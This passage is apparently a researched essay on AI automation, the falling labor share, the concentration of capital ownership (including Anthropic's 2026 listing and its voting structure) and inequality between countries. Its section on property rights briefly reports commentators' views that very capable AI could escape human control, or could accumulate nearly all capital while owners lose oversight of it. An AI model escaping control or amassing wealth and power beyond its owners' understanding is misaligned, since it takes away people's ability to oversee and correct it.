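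Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 61 percent of tasks automated, 4.6 units of capital per worker and a labor share of 66 percent. If technology suddenly automated more than 82 percent of tasks, before anyone had built more machines, wages would fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work. With their numbers, that is a little over a third of the starting wage.

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages | Labor share |
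|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks automated each year | grow about 2% a year | slips slightly |
| Baseline AGI | all tasks automated within 20 years | grow slightly, then collapse before full automation | falls toward zero |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks automated within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years | falls toward zero |
| Bout of automation | many tasks automated quickly, then a long tail of harder ones | collapse, then grow again from about year 9 | falls, then recovers |

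*Korinek and Suh's four scenarios. Output in the two AGI scenarios eventually grows 18 percent a year.*

Automation lowers wages, but capital accumulation raises them again because the added capital performs the automated tasks and makes the remaining human tasks scarcer. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that wages may fall even without full automation if automation is fast enough.

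In Korinek and Suh's model, the labor share depends heavily on how fast automation proceeds. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the labor share settles at about 57 percent. At 5 percent a year, wages grow by 10 percent annually, but the labor share settles near 29 percent. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages keep growing, but more slowly than output, so the labor share goes to zero. (The March 2024 version gives a labor share of one for this case, which contradicts its own growth rates and is probably a slip.) Above 18 percent, capital accumulates too slowly to keep pace with automation, and wages fall to what a machine costs for the same work and stay there.

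Two of the model's assumptions make its wage predictions more pessimistic than they might be. The first is that technology improves only by automating tasks, so a worker who is paid only what a machine would cost for the same work never becomes more productive. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well, productivity and wages both rise, although labor's share of income still declines. The second is that all workers are identical. When they let skills differ, a shrinking group who can do the hardest tasks earns more and more, while everyone else's wage falls to the cost of using a machine.

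### Work valued by the computing power it saves

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the same conclusion about the labor share but a less gloomy one about wages. He assumes that AI can do any work with enough computing power, including physical work through machines it controls, and that computing power grows without limit. Restrepo is a Yale economist and discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

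He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth doesn't require. Energy production, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks. Crafts, hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. All bottleneck work is eventually automated, because otherwise the fixed number of people doing it would limit growth. People may keep doing some supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

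A worker in this economy earns at most the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If matching an accountant's most demanding task takes ten H100 chips that each rent for $2 an hour, her time is worth $20 an hour, which is the computing cost she saves by doing the work herself. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than their replacement cost, because otherwise companies would have automated those jobs. Wages are therefore positive but stop rising with output, and nearly all further growth goes to the owners of computing power.

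If each worker is counted as the computing power needed to replace them, labor's share of income can be no larger than human work's share of all computing power. Restrepo uses estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second per person, or between 4 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^27 for the world's roughly 3.7 billion workers. The 20 million H100-equivalents that the industry had sold by the end of 2025 can do about 2 × 10^22 operations a second, at roughly 10^15 each. If AI computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would match the human total in about four to ten years. Labor's share could then be at most half, and two years later at most 8 percent. This assumes that AI can already do everything and that such growth lasts, which Epoch AI doubts.

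Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up with lower wages than before. They could always set up a zone without AI, where they would produce and earn as much as they used to, and a competitive economy would not pay them less in total than they could earn there.

This argument is compatible with the collapse in wages in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo's earlier economy has only workers and no capital, while Korinek and Suh's workers start with machines that more than double their productivity. After the collapse they earn exactly what they could produce without machines, so Restrepo's guarantee holds, but only relative to a much poorer economy. People in a zone without AI would also want tractors and buildings, and would have to outbid AI companies that could use the same steel and power more profitably. Restrepo concedes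 that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

The effect on workers would depend on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, companies automate gradually as they acquire more of it, workers move to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is software, enough computing power is already available when a program starts to work, so an occupation can lose most of its value at once. Workers whose tasks had not yet been automated would earn large premiums. Restrepo considers this second path riskier and thinks governments may need to help workers share the risk.

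### Work that stays human

A small amount of essential work that only people can do could return most income to workers. Suppose that machines can do 99 percent of tasks and that the tasks are complements, as Korinek and Suh assume. With 99 units of capital per worker, the labor share is 1 percent. With 10,000 units it is about 50 percent, and with 100,000 it is 91 percent. As machines make everything else cheap, people spend a larger part of their income on the human work that is still scarce. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why live music and health care become more expensive over time.

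But the recovery could take a long time. Korinek and Suh's economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker, so reaching 10,000 would require a more than 2,000-fold increase. As wages rise, companies can also earn more by automating the last human tasks. So the objection, like any expectation that workers will keep a large share of income, depends on growth requiring at least one task that no amount of computing power can do. Restrepo assumes that no such task exists.

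Customers might also prefer a person when a machine does the work equally well. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If society reserves enough of these jobs for people, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. Restrepo doubts that the preference is strong. He imagines an AI therapist that never tires, knows the patient perfectly and is always available, and asks who would still insist on a human.

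His example is convincing for therapy and medicine, where people mainly want the result. It is weaker for things whose value lies in a person having done them, such as a chess championship or a friend's advice. Workers' income from such things would depend on how much people spend on them. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, savers invest 56 percent of output in new capital and consume the rest. If people spent a fifth of their consumption on work they value only when a human does it, workers would get about 9 percent of national income, much less than today's share.

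Physical limits are the third source of doubt. Walking over uneven ground feels easy to people but takes a machine a great deal of computation, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. Plumbers and nurses could therefore stay scarce long after AI has taken over office work. This roughly matches Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario, a bout of automation in which wages first collapse and then recover.

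Limits on minerals, land or energy don't help workers in the same way. Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply that receives 10 percent of income. Even if automation is slow and tasks for humans never run out, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarce. The fixed resource slows the building of machines, which workers need to keep their wages up. A bottleneck raises the income of whoever owns the scarce resource, so workers benefit only when the bottleneck is their labor.

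### Whether the labor share can reach zero

Albrecht accepts that AI could raise the capital share a lot but thinks Trammell and Patel conclude too quickly that a rising share will get close to 100 percent. He argues that the labor share reaches zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if the elasticity of substitution is above 1 and capital grows forever.

Capital can grow forever only if investing always remains worthwhile. An investor in machines has to cover depreciation and also earn enough to justify not spending the money today, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent a year. AI equipment loses value quickly because better models keep replacing it, so the same progress that makes workers easier to replace also makes the machines more expensive to own. If equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year, the next machine must return about 33 percent a year,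 however many machines already exist. Otherwise investment stops, and the capital share settles at perhaps 50 to 80 percent.

The hundredfold example shows how demanding this condition is. If all capital is worth three years of national income, a capital share of one third implies a return of about 11 percent before depreciation. With an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase in capital would push the return down to 4.4 percent, and hardly anyone would invest that much. If AI also made the whole economy five times as productive, investors who required a 33 percent return would stop adding capital when capital per worker reached about 6.5 times its starting level, and the capital share would then be 56 percent. For them to keep adding capital forever, the economy would have to become about nine times as productive.

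Albrecht's other route, perfect substitution, also needs growing capital. He writes that labor would become worthless, but in both Korinek and Suh's and Restrepo's models, each worker still earns as much as the machine that could do the job. The labor share approaches zero only because the number of machines keeps growing, which depends on how productive they are. Korinek and Suh assume that a fully automated economy produces goods worth half the value of its capital every year, above Albrecht's threshold of about 33 percent. Raising depreciation to 30 percent in their model would still leave growth at 8 percent a year, down from 18. Nobody has measured how much capital would produce without workers because no economy has run without them.

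Albrecht is right that easy substitution of capital for labor would not by itself take the labor share to zero. But he finds a large rise in the capital share plausible, and a capital share of 70 percent would be far above the 20 to 40 percent that rich countries have had.

### The labor share in 2026

American workers' share of income is at its lowest on record. In the third quarter of 2026, their pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, which is all income earned in producing the country's output, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The share peaked at about 58 percent in 1970. The year 2026 will probably be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

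The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) measures the labor share differently. It covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP, and counts part of self-employed people's income as pay by assuming that they earn as much per hour as employees. By this measure, the labor share fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

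Most of the fall in workers' share of income happened before today's AI existed. By the business measure, their share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Economists blame cheaper computers, imports from countries such as China, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital, and the growth of very profitable companies with few employees. Some of the fall is due to accounting, because partners in law firms and hedge funds often take their earnings as a share of profits, which the Commerce Department doesn't count as pay.

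The changes since the pandemic are harder to explain. Pre-tax domestic corporate profits rose from an average of 9 percent of income in the year before the pandemic to a record 13.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Technology companies' share of S&P 500 profits rose from less than 20 percent to about 30 percent. These companies employ few people relative to their profits. Google's parent company earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

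AI has contributed to the fall in workers' share of income at least through the profits of the companies that supply it. Nvidia's profit in its latest quarter equaled about 0.8 percent of U.S. gross domestic income, up from less than 0.1 percent before the pandemic. Without that profit, workers' share of the remaining income would be 50.0 percent instead of 49.6, so Nvidia's profit accounts for about 0.4 points of the 8.4-point fall since 1970. The profits of other chip and cloud companies would add to this. These profits come from building data centers, and they could shrink if competition or a crash lowered chip prices.

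The effect of AI replacing workers is much less certain. Karabarbounis thinks AI could already be lowering the labor share, because it does tasks that highly paid people used to do, and a computer science graduate may now have to settle for a job that pays less. He does not estimate the size of the effect. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, cites the economist Gregory Daco, who holds that the recent productivity gains predate AI. If Daco is right, AI has had little time to shift income to owners by replacing workers.

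Gross domestic income includes money that only replaces worn-out equipment. If AI chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, a large part of what they earn is needed to replace them. As AI investment grows, capital's share of gross income will overstate how much richer owners are getting.

Some forecasts have the labor share falling much faster from now on. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, an article hostile to the AI industry, reports that the share drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 in the most extreme of three scenarios Anthropic published before it went public. That would be a bigger fall than in the last half century. In the same scenario, the economy grows 15 percent a year and nearly one in five knowledge workers lose their jobs. Two years of such growth would leave total pay about where it started despite the lower share, but people without jobs would receive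 none of it.

### Britain from 1780 to 1840

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of output rising much faster than wages for decades. In a 2009 article, the economic historian Robert Allen called the period *Engels' Pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in 1845. By the estimates Allen used, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. The rate of profit doubled between 1800 and 1840.

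If wages and output had been adjusted for inflation with the same price index, the labor share would have fallen by nearly a quarter, for example from 60 to 46 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent, which on the same assumption would have raised the share by about a sixth.

Historians disagree about both halves of the comparison. Charles Feinstein, in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), found that the living standard of an average working-class family improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark's 2005 wage series for building workers grows considerably faster. Allen replied in *Pessimism Preserved* (2007) that Clark had mismeasured the cost of living and that correcting his mistakes brings the two series much closer together.

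Nicholas Crafts raised a more basic objection in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022). Workers spent most of their wages on food, which became expensive compared with the cotton and iron that British factories made. Wages could therefore buy little more food, but measured against the prices of British products, they kept pace with output per worker. Crafts found that the labor share changed little and advised economists to look elsewhere for an example of machines taking income from workers. If he is right, workers did live through a pause, but much of it was due to expensive food and little to a shift of income to factory owners.

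Allen's account of why wages caught up is closer to the theories about AI. New machinery raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so profits rose. Factory owners and landowners saved and invested part of this income, and by about the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new technology. Capital and labor were strong complements in Allen's model, so once machines were plentiful, workers became the scarce factor and their wages rose with productivity. Other changes also helped, including cheaper imported grain after Parliament repealed the grain tariffs known as the Corn Laws in 1846.

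The bout of automation that Korinek and Suh model follows the same course but takes about nine years, because their machines pay for themselves much faster than Victorian ones did. In both cases, the owners' investment eventually raises wages because the additional machines still require workers. Under full automation they would not, so more investment would make the owners richer while each worker earned what a machine to replace them would cost.

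New kinds of work also helped British workers, as railways needed drivers and growing companies needed clerks. Korinek and Suh doubt that new jobs would protect workers from AI, because a new job usually combines old abilities in a new way. Writing instructions for chatbots is a recent occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. An AI that could already do each of these things could do the new job from the day it appeared.

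## Ownership of capital and the growth of fortunes

How much a rising capital share adds to inequality depends on who owns the capital. American wealth is already very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75. Company shares, which would probably gain more than most assets if machines took over people's work, are even more concentrated.

### Shares and houses

Trammell and Patel give the division of publicly traded shares among American households in 2023.

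| Households, ranked by wealth | Percentage of all public shares | Average holding (multiple of the national average) |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 |
| Poorest half | 1% | 0.02 |

If every household within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient for share ownership would be 0.90. The true figure is probably higher, because holdings within the top 1 percent are also very unequal. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares.

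About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is a poor asset to hold during a leap in automation, because nobody needs it to make chips, robots or energy. Little of its value comes from the land, and the rest comes from the building, which wears out, and from being near other people and their jobs. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Homeowners would still have somewhere to live. Land in the most desirable places could become much more expensive, but few people in the poorer half own any there.

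### From a high capital share to a high Gini

If all income came from capital and every dollar of wealth earned the same return, a person with ten times a neighbor's wealth would have ten times the income, and incomes would be exactly as unequal as wealth. The American income Gini before redistribution would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75 without anyone buying or selling an asset.

Assuming that everyone earns the same return on capital understates inequality if poorer people own houses and richer people own companies. In the example from the first section, the richest 1 percent owned 35 percent of capital and received 34 percent of national income once the capital share reached 95 percent. If capital income were instead divided in proportion to stock ownership, they would receive about 52 percent.

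Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to settle at some high level, perhaps a Gini of 0.95 (a figure they do not derive), if everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no sudden losses, saves the same fraction of income and earns the same return. But they mainly argue that the rich will continue to save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns, which would keep inequality from settling.

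### How a small difference in growth compounds

If a family lives entirely on capital, its wealth grows at the rate of return multiplied by the fraction of income it saves. At a return of 10 percent, the wealth of a family that saves 80 percent of its income grows 8 percent a year, and that of a family that saves half grows 5 percent. Unequal returns could produce the same 3-point gap between families that both save 60 percent, for example if one earned 12 percent and the other 7.

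Let *w* be the fraction of all capital that a group owns at the start, and *g* the amount by which its wealth grows faster each year than everyone else's, continuously compounded. After *t* years the group owns

*w* × e^(*gt*) / (*w* × e^(*gt*) + 1 − *w*)

where e is about 2.718. With a gap of 3 points a year, e^(*gt*) reaches 4.48 after 50 years. A group that began with $35 for every $65 in other hands would then have the equivalent of $157 for every $65, which is 71 percent of the total.

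| Growth advantage | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 37% | 41% | 47% | 59% |
| 3 points a year | 42% | 53% | 71% | 92% |
| 5 points a year | 47% | 65% | 87% | 99% |

*Percentage of all capital owned by a group that starts with 35 percent.*

Faster growth would speed this up. If automation raised the return from 10 to 30 percent and the two families' saving habits stayed the same, their annual growth rates would differ by 9 percentage points, and the rise from 35 to 71 percent would take less than 17 years.

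The richest tenth of Americans held roughly 80 percent of the country's wealth in 1910, and their share fell over the following century. If their wealth had grown 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, their share would have reached about 99 percent. Wars, taxes and the Depression explain part of the fall. The rest of the population also had wages to save from, and investment by the rich helped to raise those wages. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove this check on concentration, since a household without capital would have almost no income to save.

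Albrecht doubts that the capital share can get close to 100 percent, but for simplicity his model leaves out how unevenly people own capital. A ceiling on the capital share would therefore limit the concentration of income less than it might seem to. If the capital share stopped at 70 percent but the richest 1 percent owned 71 percent of capital, they would receive about 52 percent of national income, compared with 17 percent at the start of the example. However, a ceiling would leave people some wages to save from, which would slow the concentration of ownership.

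Attitudes to risk can concentrate wealth even among people who save equally and can buy the same assets. For example, an investment might either gain 50 percent or lose 40 percent each year, with equal chances. It gains 5 percent on average, but one good year and one bad year together turn $100 into $90, so someone who puts everything into it will almost certainly lose most of their money over time. Someone who keeps a quarter of their wealth in it and the rest in cash turns $100 into $101.25 over the same two years. A quarter is the best fraction for long-run growth here, according to a formula called the Kelly rule. Trammell and Patel point out that people who invest roughly this way will, given enough time, own nearly everything. The result holds only as time goes to infinity, so it does not predict the distribution of wealth in any particular century.

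### Private companies and the 2026 listings

Large investors can earn higher returns because research has a fixed cost. A fund with a $1 billion stake in a company can investigate it for $1 million, or 0.1 percent of the stake, which no small saver could afford. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010.

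Some investments are closed to small savers. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. Such a company would make its secrets less valuable by explaining them to the public, so it raises money from a few investors who can examine them privately. Better AI could reverse the trend by making these companies easier to value, or by making it cheaper to pool small savings.

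In December 2025, Trammell and Patel gave xAI as an example of a company that the sultan of Oman could invest in but an ordinary American's retirement account could not. That example was out of date by June 2026, when SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed its shares and raised $75 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The company and its founders sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, and companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion privately. OpenAI has postponed its listing, probably until 2027.

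The public could buy shares in Anthropic only after most of its growth so far. Sloan reports in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* that investors valued the company at $461 million in 2021. The IPO offer price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, more than 3,200 times as much. Early investors' gain per share was smaller because the company issued many new shares in between. For public buyers to make ten times their money, Anthropic would have to be worth $15 trillion, nearly half of annual US GDP.

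Small investors also struggled to get shares at the offer price of $83. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times described a Texas entrepreneur who asked for 200 shares and received four, while the asset manager BlackRock got about half of the roughly $10 billion it wanted. Access to a listing does not guarantee high returns. Trading opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which left buyers at the offer price up 17 percent and those who bought at the opening down 13 percent. SpaceX shares jumped from $135 to more than $200 after their listing, but by mid-November they were back near $135.

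Ordinary savers will own some of Anthropic through index funds, which buy shares in every large listed company. One research firm estimates that these funds will buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. But the offering covered only about 5 percent of the company, so the funds would own less than 2 percent of Anthropic. Retirement accounts already had an indirect stake through Amazon and Google, which invested in Anthropic while it was private. Savers hold all of these stakes by owning public shares, and the poorer half of Americans own 1 percent of those shares.

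Trammell and Patel suspect that fewer companies will go public as wealth concentrates, since a company has little reason to sell shares to the public if a few investors own nearly everything. For now, the cost of building AI gives companies a reason to go public. Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing power, more than private investors had ever invested in it.

The listing also created new fortunes. Anthropic's seven founders became billionaires less than two years ago. Together they own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation cited by The Korea Times. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's $1.5tn IPO puts seven co-founders on path to $20bn fortunes each* reports that thousands of employees had paper gains of $119 billion on their stock options at the end of September. The heirs of old money are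 therefore not taking everything. Trammell and Patel accept that new companies change who is richest, and they expect this to end only when machines can found companies as well as people can. The machines' owners would then receive what founders earn now.

### Control without ownership

Anthropic's founders will keep control of the company even if they sell or give away almost all of it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, describes the company's five classes of shares.

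| Class | Held by | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | yes | one per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F (one share) | a company belonging to the seven founders | none | 50.1% on most matters |
| T (one share) | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | none | elects a majority of the board |
| N | mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | yes | none, except where the law requires |
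| E | employees other than the founders | none | certain limited matters |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. New shares cannot dilute the Class F share, but it lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in their company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). To stay in, a founder must keep 2 percent of the Class A shares he or she held at the listing. All seven could therefore give away 98 percent of their holdings, keep about 0.2 percent of Anthropic, and still outvote every other shareholder.

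The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a second center of control. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and are supposed to represent its public mission. Four of the five seats are filled, one of them by Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The trust chooses most of the directors, and its power has no end date. But the founders and employees acting together can overrule it, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterwards.

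Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good alongside shareholders' profits, which could let them refuse a takeover. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors could not have turned down Musk's high bid on the ground that he was the wrong owner. Other experts told the station that Anthropic has wide leeway to judge for itself whether it is benefiting society.

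This arrangement complicates a main reason Trammell and Patel give for redistributing capital, that spreading ownership also spreads power. If every American received an equal number of Anthropic's Class A shares, each would collect an equal part of its profits, but the seven founders would still win every ordinary vote. The Class F share that gives the founders this control brings them no income.

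Such structures are becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of American listings in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Investors have little financial reason to object, since technology companies that listed with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The voting structure may not have caused these higher returns, because founders of the most promising companies may be better able to insist on control.

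### Giving, spending and inheriting

The seven founders have each pledged to give 80 percent of their shares to philanthropic causes. At the offer price, those shares would be worth almost $120 billion, and each founder would keep about $4 billion. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reached a smaller total because she used the lower price from the company's last private funding round. She reports that the pledge is voluntary and revocable, and that the founders have not settled who will receive the money or when.

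Anthropic has separately put about 5 percent of its shares, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund that may support nonprofits or pay money directly to groups of people, including workers affected by AI. The pledge and the fund together come to about $190 billion, enough for a single payment of roughly $560 to every American. That total is very large for one company's philanthropy but small compared with a large loss of wages.

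A fortune can stay concentrated after it is given away. The founders may use private foundations or donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose grants the donor recommends. Both let donors keep directing the money. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year. One that spent only the minimum and earned a 20 percent return would double in size about every five years. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to charitable trusts and foundations that spend slowly, for the same reason they expect it to go to patient families.

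Heirs have traditionally limited the size of fortunes by spending them. Today a family that wastes its money can recover, because its children can work, save and invest. Children also inherit abilities, education and connections that help them earn. Under full automation, a family that spent its capital would have no way to earn it back, and a child's place in the wealth distribution would depend almost entirely on how much wealth the parents have per child and how much of it they pass on.

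Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich families to place tighter limits on their descendants, using trusts that pay out slowly and perhaps AI agents that carry out fixed instructions for generations. This would weaken the most reliable check on old fortunes. Having several children in each generation shrinks each heir's portion but does not change the family's total share of the economy.

Inheritance might not matter if medicine advanced as quickly as everything else. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Mowshowitz expects a world with such capable machines to have solved aging. The original owners would then keep their fortunes rather than leave them to heirs who might squander them.

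### Whether property rights would survive

All these calculations assume that the law will keep recognizing today's owners. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson expects people's understanding of property to change considerably as AI makes goods abundant. He thinks very capable AI would be more likely to escape human control than to obey people under the property laws of 2025.

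Mowshowitz goes further and questions whether people would remain the owners. If the law let AI systems hold property, he argues, those instructed to maximize returns would accumulate wealth faster than any human investor and end up with nearly all the capital. If the law forbade it, AI systems would find it hard to make contracts and do business. Companies already use trading software that owns nothing, so machines could manage capital without owning it. But an owner who could not follow what the software was doing would have little control, even while receiving the income.

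Russian landowners lost their estates in the revolution of 1917, while many British aristocrats kept theirs throughout the Industrial Revolution. In both cases politics decided the outcome more than technology did. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about AI. He would expect voters to tax or confiscate extreme fortunes if they kept real control over governments. Otherwise, he argues, the future would belong to whoever had taken control. The objection therefore weakens Trammell and Patel's prediction about who the owners will be, but gives little reason to expect many owners.

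### Whether competition passes the gains to customers

In response to Trammell and Patel, the investor Garry Tan argued that open markets help people more than redistribution does, because competition lowers prices and improves quality. Trammell and Patel concede that earlier technologies worked this way. Most of the growth that railroads made possible went to people who traded goods that had become cheaper to transport, rather than to railroad owners.

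Lower prices help only households that have income to spend. If prices fell by 80 percent, a household receiving $10,000 a year from savings could buy as much as $50,000 used to buy. The quarter of Americans without any net wealth would depend on whatever wages remained, on gifts or on the government. Mowshowitz, who generally favors markets, calls Tan's reply "a maximally terrible response" for this reason, though he thinks a very small tax could support everyone in such a rich economy.

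Competition also removes only the rent that owners receive, not the ordinary return that leads people to invest in machines. If machines did nearly all the work, that return would be most of national income.

### Inequality amid plenty

Thompson's other main objection is that a fully automated world sounds wonderful for everyone. If machines can do every job, they can supply everyone with food, clothing and services, and he wonders why it would matter who owns the machines. Mowshowitz agrees that a large gap is tolerable when the poorer side has plenty. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without aging, even if other people owned galaxies. He also cites a review of studies in *Nature* that found no general link between economic inequality and poor well-being or mental health. Those studies are only weak evidence about a society with a Gini of 0.95, because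 the societies they cover are far more equal.

Patel disagrees. According to Mowshowitz, Patel thinks it would be hard to justify heirs of Google's co-founder Larry Page owning galaxies even if everyone else had an income of $10 million a year. Thompson accepts that people judge their lives by comparison with others, and blames social media for showing them richer people. But he argues that if envy persists in a world of plenty, so should the desire for human company, art and performance, and people will pay one another for these.

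Both could well persist, but most of the gap would remain if people paid one another for human company. Even if such work made up a fifth of all consumption in Korinek and Suh's automated economy, workers would receive only about 9 percent of income.

Relative wealth would also decide who gets the things that machines cannot make more of. However rich a town becomes, its 100 seafront houses can hold only 100 families, and the highest bidders will live there. Political influence is also scarce, because more of it for one person means less for others. Mowshowitz considers this the good argument against extreme inequality. He quotes Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, who used to say that technology billionaires did not turn their money into political power but now says he can no longer claim that of all of them.

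## Inequality between countries

Poor countries, like poor households, own little capital. They have been able to narrow the gap with rich countries because they have many workers whose output can rise quickly, but this advantage may disappear if machines can do the work instead.

### How poor countries catch up

Catch-up growth is the fast growth of a poorer country that adopts equipment and methods already in use elsewhere. Such a country can import proven machines for people who have been working by hand, while the richest economies have to invent new technology to keep growing.

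Suppose two countries use the same technology, a third of income in each goes to capital, and the poorer country has a tenth as much capital per worker. Its output per worker is then about 46 percent of the richer country's (0.1 to the power of one third), and a dollar invested there earns about 4.6 times as much. Actual differences in returns are much smaller, because poor countries tend to have fewer skilled workers, weaker courts and less reliable electricity. Where higher returns attract investment, the new machines raise wages.

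*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) describes how East Asia grew by exporting manufactured goods. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to specialize in rice. It chose industry instead, starting with simple goods that cheap labor could make and moving on to more complex ones. Exports brought in jobs, tax revenue, foreign currency and technical knowledge at the same time.

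*The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (2021), by Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian, finds that poorer countries in general began to catch up with richer ones only in the mid-1990s, and slowly. Trammell and Patel write that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, which probably overstates how long this has been happening. Average growth in developing economies is now the weakest in three decades, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), so a slowdown in catch-up during the 2020s is not in itself evidence that AI caused it.

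### When machines replace workers

Korinek and Stiglitz show how a labor-saving invention can make the world richer and a poor country poorer. In their model, a poor country has only labor, which it uses to make simple goods for export. Rich countries combine these goods with capital. If *K* is the world's capital, *L* its labor and *a* the capital share, world output is *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*), and the wage is

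*wage* = (1 − *a*) × (*K*/*L*)^*a*

A new technology that lets capital do more of the work raises *a*. Output per worker rises, but workers receive a smaller fraction of it. The wage falls if capital per worker, *K*/*L*, is below e^(1/(1 − *a*)), which is about 5.3 when *a* is 0.4. Capital is measured so that the new technology raises output once there is more than one unit per worker.

For example, let the world have three units of capital per worker, and let *a* rise from 0.4 to 0.5.

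| Country's capital per worker | Income per worker before | Income per worker after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.87 | −7% |
| 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.10 | none |
| 3 (world average) | 1.55 | 1.73 | +12% |
| 9 | 2.79 | 3.46 | +24% |

Countries with less than about a quarter of the world's average capital per worker lose in absolute terms. A national government could tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but no government can do this worldwide.

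These are short-run effects. As in Korinek and Suh's model, wages recover as owners build more capital, and workers can end up better off. If production also needs a scarce resource, such as land or minerals, the owners of that resource may take the gains instead.

With full automation there would be no such recovery. The country with a tenth of the capital would have a tenth of the income instead of 46 percent, and a machine would earn the same return in either place. Trammell and Patel conclude that incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital each country started with. A poor country could still gain ground by saving a larger share of its income. Foreign investment would help less than it does now, because the profits of a Californian-owned robot factory in Kenya would go to California, and the factory would pay hardly any wages in Kenya.

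So far, AI threatens a smaller share of jobs in poor countries than in rich ones. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. Generative AI could make another 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries much more productive, close to the 18.7 percent in high-income countries. But a country can also lose exports when its foreign customers automate, and a count of its own jobs at risk may not include that loss.

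### Oil, minerals and cheap electricity

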